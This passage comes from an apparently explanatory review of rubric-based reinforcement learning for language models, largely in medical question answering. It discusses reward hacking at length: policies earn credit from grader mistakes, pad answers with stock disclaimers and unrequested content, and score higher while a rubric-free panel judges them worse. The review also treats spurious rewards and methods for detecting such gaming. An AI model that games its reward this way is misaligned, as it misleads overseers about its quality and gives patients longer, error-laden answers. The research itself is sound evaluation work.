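Li and colleagues collected prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were shown a sample answer to each prompt and proposed grading criteria, which a model then merged. That model also compared two strong answers to find harder criteria that would separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. The final medical rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria.

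Li and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the best of six GPT-5.1 answers to each prompt, if that answer scored above a threshold. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the reward. They ran this second stage separately for each subject, so the two columns below come from different versions of the trained model.

| Model | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
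|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base model | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, official chat version | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Base model + imitation | 44.4 | 45.8 |
| Base model + rubric rewards | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Base model + both | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.3 | 90.8 |

The score of 22.8 comes from a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained to answer users. The official chat version, built from the same base model, scores 46.7. Ordinary post-training therefore already delivers about half of the 46.5-point rise, so the remaining 22.6 points are a fairer measure of the method.

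That is still a large gain, and it is hard to explain as circularity. Physicians wrote the test criteria, and the training grader did not score the test. The training grader and GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses as evaluator, are both OpenAI models and might share errors. But when Li and colleagues replaced the training grader with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the policy trained on rubric rewards alone scored 66.4 instead of 66.2. Imitating GPT-5.1 doesn't explain the gain either, since rubric rewards alone account for most of it.

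Rubric content also affected the score. On the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, the original rubrics led to a score of 47.7, while the new pipeline's rubrics for the same prompts led to 62.1.

The comparison with GPT-5 is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues took GPT-5's score from official reports instead of running the model, and the lead is only 2.1 points. The other scores also suggest that HealthBench measures something narrower than medical ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points below the small trained model, and a four-billion-parameter model trained in the same way reached 65.1, almost level with GPT-5. GPT-5 leads the version trained on science by 27 points on GPQA-Diamond, where phrasing can't help. But GPQA-Diamond is not a medical test, and the model that beat GPT-5 on HealthBench also beat it on LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark, by 83.2 to 80.0. Most likely,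 the model became very good at including what physicians look for in answers to typical health questions. This is useful to people who ask such questions, but it's not evidence that a 14-billion-parameter model knows more medicine than GPT-5.

### The defence of HealthBench as a test

The first argument for independence is that physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with a median of 11 per conversation. Their omissions and preferences are unlikely to match those of GPT-5.1. If a policy trained on model-written rubrics also meets the physicians' criteria, it has learned something that both sets of criteria reward.

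OpenAI also tested HealthBench's grader, in a larger check than most studies of LLM judges offer. As Yang and colleagues summarise the results, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement with one another in five of the benchmark's seven themes. It ranked in the top half of the physicians in six themes and never in the bottom third.

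However, the check covers only GPT-4.1, while Gunjal and colleagues scored their answers with gpt-4o-mini, and Lan and colleagues apparently with Qwen3-32B. Like other agreement tests, the check also used a fixed set of answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger. That verifier had no reference answers and the test involved no reinforcement learning, so the figures may not carry over to HealthBench, but they do show that a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers.

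### Health-SCORE's separation of training and test

Yang and colleagues, at Optum AI, built Health-SCORE to avoid circular evaluation. They began with the criteria for one HealthBench theme, tasks that involve a patient's data. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, experts corrected the groups, and each group became one general criterion, for 29 in total. One forbids inventing clinical information that the user did not report. For each prompt, a language model rates the criteria for relevance and keeps the relevant ones, about 11.5 on average. The reward is the average of the grader's verdicts on these, with a deduction for each fault.

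The test uses the physicians' original criteria for new conversations. Yang and colleagues also tested on HealthBench-Hard and on an English translation of CSEDB, a Chinese clinical benchmark whose criteria cover safety and effectiveness. CSEDB is the most independent of the three because none of its criteria went into the 29.

On all three tests, including CSEDB, policies with 8 and 32 billion parameters did better with Health-SCORE than with one generic instruction, five fixed dimensions, or rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. On the original theme, the smaller model scored 0.345 with Health-SCORE, 0.321 with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 0.278 with the generic instruction. The theme has only 477 conversations in total, so the gap between Health-SCORE and GPT-4.1's rubrics may be partly due to chance.

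In one printed example of the gain, a user described a child's ear infection and asked for a SOAP note, a standard four-part clinical record. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model mentioned a bulging eardrum, which nobody had reported, and scored −0.25. The trained model included only the reported facts and scored 0.82. A doctor would prefer the second note, though writing it took no more medical knowledge than the first.

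The gains do not come from longer answers, which judges often score higher. The trained model averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model. Yang and colleagues also repeated one evaluation with o3 instead of GPT-4.1 as the judge and got almost the same scores. But GPT-5 wrote the answers in that evaluation, so the check doesn't show whether a policy trained on a rubric reward has learned to score well with one particular judge.

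In that evaluation, Yang and colleagues did not train GPT-5 and only added the relevant criteria to its prompt. As judged by GPT-4.1, its score for context awareness rose from 0.23 to 0.50 and its score for communication from 0.54 to 0.65, while accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. GPT-5 acquired no medical knowledge between the two measurements, so a large part of some HealthBench scores must depend on knowing what the physicians look for. Health-SCORE's trained policies also had the criteria in their prompts during training, which makes it harder to say how much of their gain is medical skill.

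### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Circularity concerns what the policy learned from the reward. Research on mathematics has raised the more basic possibility that a score can rise even when the policy learns nothing from the reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with several rewards, including some that did not favor correct answers. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points in 300 steps. Rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1 points. Rewards of 1 or 0 assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer that put something in the required box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

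The effect depended on both the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under the useless rewards. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to something the model already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. In the 2026 revision, they attribute this increase to GRPO's cap on how far one update can move an answer's probability, which they argue favours behaviour that is already common.

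Other papers dispute the cause and extent of the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the contamination explanation and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that useless rewards helped a Llama model, but only on some kinds of logic puzzle.

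The newest experiments show that contamination does not fully explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved stages of OLMo-2, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained each stage 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. When the later stage had written the answers, the earlier stage gained 2.9 points on average and the later stage gained 13.7. Since everything else was equal, the difference must come from the models.

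In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but most random-reward runs gain far less than the best one. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. Training can apparently make a model use abilities it already has if something in the prompt triggers them.

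These results concern mathematics and logic, and random rewards may not improve medical answers as judged by physicians. But every study in the table of overlaps trained a Qwen model, the family in which useless rewards have produced the largest gains. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in the field that trained a policy also used a Qwen model. RubricHub started from a base model that can already produce passable medical answers but seldom does, and almost any training might bring out that existing ability.

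One result suggests that rubric gains depend on the content of the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which negating the rubrics lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it much less. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewarding wrong answers worked almost as well as rewarding right ones. But the negation result doesn't establish whether the policy learns better medicine or the conventions of a particular set of criteria, because reversing the reward would lower the score in either case.

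### Runs that would separate learning from artefact

The easiest control is a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. The gap between the two can be small. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a single odd prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. In rubric research, the equivalent is to give the untrained model the general criteria and ask it to meet them, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-5. Training is needed to explain only the gain beyond what this prompt achieves.

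A second control replaces the rubric reward with random numbers and keeps the prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. It needs no grader, so it costs less than the run it checks. Neither RubricHub nor Health-SCORE includes it among its baselines. One such run isn't enough, because Mao and colleagues found that the same recipe can gain almost nothing or 50 points depending on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi recommend running random-reward and format-reward baselines on more than one model family and using a test newer than the model.

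A developer could also give each prompt the rubric of a different prompt on the same subject. Criteria about the bicarbonate dose would then no longer apply, but general ones, such as recommending a follow-up visit, still would. A policy that gained as much from these mismatched rubrics as from the right ones would have learned general conventions.

Measuring the effect of a shared grader takes two graders, A and B, and two policies, one trained with each. Both graders then evaluate both policies. Let $S_{XY}$ be the score of the policy trained with $X$ when $Y$ evaluates it. The part of A's apparent advantage that exists only in A's eyes is

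$$(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) - (S_{AB} - S_{BB})$$

Suppose model A gives the policy trained with A as grader a score of 60 and the other policy 50, while model B gives the same two policies 48 and 47. The first policy leads by 10 points under A and by 1 point under B, so 9 points of the lead are specific to A. Comparing leads instead of raw scores removes any difference in how strictly the two models grade. Lower scores from a second evaluator are not in themselves a sign of reward hacking, because that evaluator may be stricter.

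*QUBRIC* covers half of this design by swapping graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated all three policies and did not favour the one it had graded in training. This suggests that using the same grader for training and evaluation need not inflate scores much in a short run with precise criteria, but it is weak evidence about runs as long as those of Liu and colleagues.

Even the full design misses errors that A and B share. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing evaluators from different companies and by measuring the grader's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi advise. But if nine frontier judges amount to about two independent votes, adding more models will soon stop helping, and physicians will also have to read and check some of the answers.

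## Do the gains reach qualities that no criterion names?

Even when independent evaluators confirm that an answer meets its criteria, it may not be a better answer, because the rubric may omit things the reader cares about. To judge whether it is better, evaluators must compare answers without seeing the rubric. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, made that comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, released in May 2026. They also measured how much of the reward came from grader mistakes, to distinguish bad grading from an incomplete rubric.

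### Credit for criteria that the answers do not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did two otherwise identical runs, one with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong grader (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers on the same criteria but gave no reward in training. On the starting model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

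To follow the grader's mistakes through training, they defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps they listed the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. The policy had apparently just learned to meet these. The exploitation rate is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N \, J}{\sum w \, N}$$

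The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training grader newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the grader newly credits an answer to the bicarbonate question with the dose (weight 1.0), the calculation (0.7) and the reading of the base deficit (0.3). If the panel unanimously rejects only the calculation, the rate is 0.7 out of 2.0, or 35%. The estimate is conservative because a mistake goes uncounted if even one panel member disagrees with the rejection.

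The rise from 39% to 65% cited earlier is this rate in the weak grader's medical run. In science, the rate rose from 63% to 75%. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains were therefore credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

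They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea in place of the exact claim. An answer that recommends "partial correction" without a number could get credit for the bicarbonate dose criterion in this last way. The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

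HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned, followed the same pattern. The starting model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that score.

Since a panel of frontier models is expensive to run, the group also looked for a warning sign that needs no evaluator. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could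 use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap only compares the policy with its own rubric-guided answers, so it cannot detect the loss of qualities that the rubric leaves out.

This check is also relevant to the prompting control discussed earlier. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model met criteria carrying 75% of the rubric's weight in medicine. No policy trained by reinforcement learning came near that without seeing the rubric.

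### The same answers with and without the rubric

The strong grader made few mistakes, so its medical run is the fairest test of whether the rubric itself was adequate. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both comparisons produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the starting model without it.

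The rubric-free panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel members agreed on the direction of the overall change. Using a strong grader cut the overall decline by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But even in science, the better of the two subjects, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it was trained from.

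The size of the reversal probably depends on the judges' instructions. Under the rubric-free prompt, judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and count false claims. According to the prompt, a response listing many items with several mistakes "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate". Judges also had to rate five dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score. These instructions primed them to dislike what the trained model does. Someone who wanted a thorough reference answer might choose differently.

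The factual correctness score may have dropped because the answers got longer, so the drop doesn't show that the model came to know less medicine. The scale counts errors, with a 5 meaning one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meaning three or four. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained many more claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error and an answer with 28 contains about three, so the score drops by two points although each claim is as reliable as before. In the group's own analysis, as a policy met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The longer answer is still worse for a patient, because it contains more false statements to act on.

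Mahmoud and colleagues state other limits of the study. They could afford only one training run per configuration, so they did not measure how much results vary by chance between runs. The panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the graders. It agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human raters agree with one another, but the experts had judged individual criteria. No person compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, and the central result rests on that comparison.

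On HealthBench conversations the reversal was milder. With the benchmark's physician-written criteria, the panel favoured the trained model on 487 of 718 prompts with clear winners, and without them it favoured the starting model on 407. The overall rating fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that the answers lengthened less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of almost 3.

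The same model's HealthBench score had risen by about ten points. A model's score on an independent, physician-written rubric can therefore rise even when a panel of frontier models judges its answers worse overall.

### Criteria that ask for something to be there

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Absence criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

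| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, all | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Presence: specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence, all | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Absence: no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain by far was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can supply with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. Scores on the absence criteria as a group barely changed. The bicarbonate rubric is an extreme case of the same imbalance, because all seven of its criteria, including the pitfall, require something to be present.

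The imbalance has a practical cause. A rubric author can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can mislead, digress or overstate. A criterion against false statements also has a weakness when it is graded only as met or not met. An answer loses all the credit with its first error, so further errors carry no penalty. Answers had already lost almost two thirds of the weight on such criteria before training began, so most could add another false claim without penalty.

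These findings are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rubric with more absence criteria, and they name that experiment as a next step.

### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum, which gives each criterion a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. A policy that gets the crucial decision wrong can make up the points with easy advice that nobody asked for.

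The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 GRPO steps, three times with different random seeds. They measured rubric coverage, which is the usual HealthBench score, and appropriateness. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on for whole classes of HealthBench conversations, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. None of these criteria were in the training rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from a different company than the training grader, scored both measures.

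Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from the untrained model's 54.1 to 26.0. With an eight-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

To see why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, less than the change from rewording the answer. A policy could therefore delete the key recommendation, add one medical term, and still receive a much higher reward.

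Their remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. In each group the criteria earn credit only if all of them hold. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight and $c_i$ is the verdict on criterion $i$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only when every verdict in the group is 1. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph before training, and the grader gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming something that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

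On the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that omitted some laboratory values and an answer that never gave a dose both earned 4.3 out of 5.3 earlier. Suppose the criteria are now split into three groups: the four on the dose and its calculation (total weight 3.4), the two on the patient's values (1.0), and the warning (0.9). The answer that omits some laboratory values still earns 4.3, or 0.81 of the total. The answer without a dose loses the whole first group and earns 1.9, or 0.36, so GRPO would now strongly favor the answer that includes the dose.

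Grouping does nothing about the false sentence on potassium, though, which only a failure clause about false or harmful statements could catch.

### What grouping recovered

The researchers changed one thing at a time in the medical runs. The criteria kept their original wording in every row below except those for ProRubric and the added criterion.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
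| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score (implicit aggregation) | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

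Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost without reducing coverage. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than implicit aggregation, which also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. It did better than implicit aggregation in science, where the criteria require derivations and neither grouping nor a single overall score helped much.

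*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to aggregation, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. The table supports both explanations. Adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping did. That criterion is whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Grouping and the added criterion together recovered 17.1 points, and 11 points of the loss remained. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers almost the same thing the test measures. That overlap makes the result informative about unnamed qualities, because it shows that naming the quality brought part of it back.

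It brought back only part because graders apply such a criterion badly. The training grader marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the figure to 82%, but deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the unfavourable verdicts on the untrained model's answers and judged about half of them unwarranted. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a different failure on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. If a rubric author simply adds "is not too long" to every rubric, the grader may seldom enforce it.

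The medical losses look large partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a strict judge. When a model from the training grader's family was the judge, coverage still rose, but appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another, although no physician scored the trained models. The evidence supports the direction of the result well, but not its size.

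By contrast, fine-tuning the same model to imitate the best of several rubric-scored answers per prompt, with no reinforcement learning, raised its appropriateness score to 66.3, above the untrained model's. Its HealthBench score rose to 35.1, about level with ProRubric's. The data contained good examples, but the weighted-sum reward led the policy away from them. The imitating model did worse on science, where its GPQA-Diamond score fell by 5.1 points.

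### How early the erosion starts

The planted-bias experiment by Wang and colleagues from June 2026 gives a reason to expect this kind of loss early in training. A policy found a shortcut sooner when good answers already contained the favoured feature, and exploited it faster when the feature was easy for it to produce. Adding relevant-sounding material meets both conditions, because complete answers really are better at first and any language model can add a paragraph. The reward for completeness would then start to encourage padding almost at once.

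*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies and saved them every 50 steps. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, even the policy trained with the weak grader kept improving on HealthBench until step 200. A developer who stops training when the rubric score peaks would therefore stop much too late to preserve the qualities that the rubric leaves out.

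Wang and colleagues also tested their policies on general benchmarks. Without any planted bias, the policy that improved on HealthBench gained only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard and lost slightly on a writing benchmark. Training on instructions raised the score on a related instruction test by 1.6 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.8. These gains stayed close to what the criteria covered. The policy that had learned to praise itself during instruction training dropped 8 points on the instruction test but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, against 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator shared some of the preferences the policy had learned. An evaluator that works without the rubric avoids the rubric's omissions, but its own preferences can still affect the scores.

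### Gains on tests that no rubric was written for

The best evidence in the other direction comes from *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai et al., Los Alamos National Laboratory), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a grader that had access to source documents hidden from the policy. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions and rubrics. During training, gpt-oss-20b graded each answer against 5 to 10 weighted criteria.

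On held-out questions of the same kind, the rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while a model trained only to imitate question-and-answer pairs from the documents reached 41.8%. The same small model graded the answers in both training and testing, so these scores have the circularity problem described in the previous section. The tests in the next table avoid this problem because a program checks each final number or chosen letter against an answer key. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA Main is the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond was selected.

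| Test | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% | +0.91 |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% | +2.82 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% | +8.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | +8.08 |

The GSM8K gain is twelve more correct answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The MATH gain is less likely to be chance because it covers 5,000 problems. On GPQA-Diamond the gain is sixteen questions out of 198, much more than the four or five implied by the 7% relative gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported. Every Diamond question is also in Main. On the 250 questions that are only in Main, the score rose from 26.0% to 35.2%, so the gain does not depend on the shared questions.

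Three features of the study make the gains more credible. Bhattarai and colleagues chose the final policy by its held-out rubric score, not by its results on these tests. They used the same prompts and scoring script before and after training. The policy was also a Llama model, and in the experiments with useless rewards described earlier, Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse.

But the controls are weak. Bhattarai and colleagues compared the trained policy only with its starting point. They tested the imitating model on the rubric questions but not on these four benchmarks, so the gains could come from reading about science in any form. They did not train a policy with random or format-only rewards. They report a single run without confidence intervals and tell readers to treat the gains as single-run evidence.

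The untrained model's GPQA scores raise another doubt, because both are about 25%, no better than random guessing. A model at that level can gain points without getting better at science, by learning to reason before it picks a letter or to state its choice in a form the script can read. Bhattarai and colleagues expect something like this and call the transfer behavioural and not factual. They think the rubrics teach precision, attention to constraints and step-by-step justification, which help on any hard question. The size of the GPQA gain relative to the mathematics gains fits that idea, since the training questions were technical and seldom asked for a calculation.

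### An account that fits both sets of results

Rubric training improved reasoning in one study and made answers worse in the others, so the results seem to conflict. The following interpretation reconciles them, but it is an inference that no study has tested as a whole.

Presence criteria reward a policy for using relevant facts and connecting them, which may build habits that also help on examinations. They give little reward for restraint, overall accuracy or relevance, and each extra paragraph has some chance of meeting one more criterion, so these qualities erode. A multiple-choice examination can't detect the erosion because it scores only the answer letter, whether the reasoning before it ran to 500 characters or 5,000, and even if that reasoning included a false aside about potassium. A patient or a rubric-free evaluator has to read the whole response.

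*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a direct check because it measured both GPQA-Diamond scores and the appropriateness of answers for the same science policies. Ordinary rubric training raised the average GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 44.7 for the four-billion-parameter model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the larger one. The smaller model's three runs scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, so its gain is uncertain. Its appropriateness, measured here by four general criteria, fell by 11.2 points, with a decline in every run. Two of the four criteria account for most of the loss. On the science questions examined more closely, the share of answers that avoided redundancy fell by about 35 points, and the share that fitted the user's context fell by 14 to 18. The share that addressed the main request rose by 1 point.

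Two judges that saw no rubric disagreed about these science answers. In pairs where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's about 90% of the time. The answers had become more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently valued completeness differently. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, which replicates Mahmoud and colleagues' finding with different policies, graders and judges.

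Medical rubric training did not improve scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6, and the larger model's stayed at about 69. If rubrics taught transferable habits in every subject, those habits should have improved scores on an exam in the trained subject. The science rubrics required derivations, whereas the medical rubrics often rewarded a mere mention, and this difference may determine whether training teaches any reasoning that can transfer.

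Creative and practical writing is the larger exception. Appropriateness rose by 16.0 points there under the ordinary weighted sum, even though the policy could earn almost as much reward by adding unrequested material as it could in medicine. The researchers could not explain the rise, but they suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end.

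## Can the trained model become better than its grader?

Even a rubric that lists every quality readers care about needs a grader that can recognise those qualities in an answer. Checking against an answer key doesn't require this ability. When the grader is a language model, sceptics expect the trained model to stop improving near the grader's level, while supporters expect good criteria to help it surpass the grader. They disagree partly because "better than the grader" can mean different things.

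### What it means to surpass a grader

A policy can surpass its grader at the task, meaning that it writes better answers to the same prompts than the grader would. This is the easier of the two ways to surpass a grader. GPT-4o-mini might give the wrong bicarbonate dose if a doctor asked for it, but still be able to check whether another model's answer recommends about 150 mEq.

A policy can also keep improving after its grader can no longer tell which of two answers is better. GRPO makes this hard because answers with equal scores give it nothing to learn from. Any further improvement has to come indirectly, for example from habits the policy learned on criteria the grader could still judge.

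The sceptics' alternative is that the policy surpasses its grader in neither sense and only learns how to get credit from it.

### Why a weak grader might be enough

Checking an answer can be easier than writing one, and some evidence suggests that grading doesn't need a very capable model. In a comparison of grading formats, Zhang and colleagues trained the same small policies with a 3-billion-parameter grader and with a 20-billion-parameter one, then scored the results with the larger gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.260 on HealthBench with the small grader and 0.261 with the large one. The large grader did help a weaker policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.158 with it and 0.140 with the small one. Both graders were bigger than the policies, so the experiment shows that using a larger grader may add little, but it doesn't show that a policy can become better than its grader.

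Size is also a poor guide to grading ability. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tested five candidate graders on 40 answers to medical prompts before any training. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgements correlated best with the reference judgements, ahead of two candidates more than three times as large.

The rubric author may also be stronger than the grader and supply knowledge it lacks, as with the bicarbonate dose. Zhang and colleagues got similar policies when they swapped graders in *QUBRIC*, and concluded that a grader's general capability matters less than how reliably it applies the rubric and how well it distinguishes between answers. The frontier grader also rewarded longer answers, so more of the policy's answers hit the length limit.

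A weak grader can even lead to better rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model learned to write rubrics for a particular grader. When the grader had 1.7 billion parameters, the model had to write precise, fine-grained criteria, and the resulting policies were better than those trained with graders of up to 32 billion parameters, which tolerated vague criteria.

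Supporters can also point out that a grader's random mistakes average out over thousands of answers.

### One criterion and an imperfect grader

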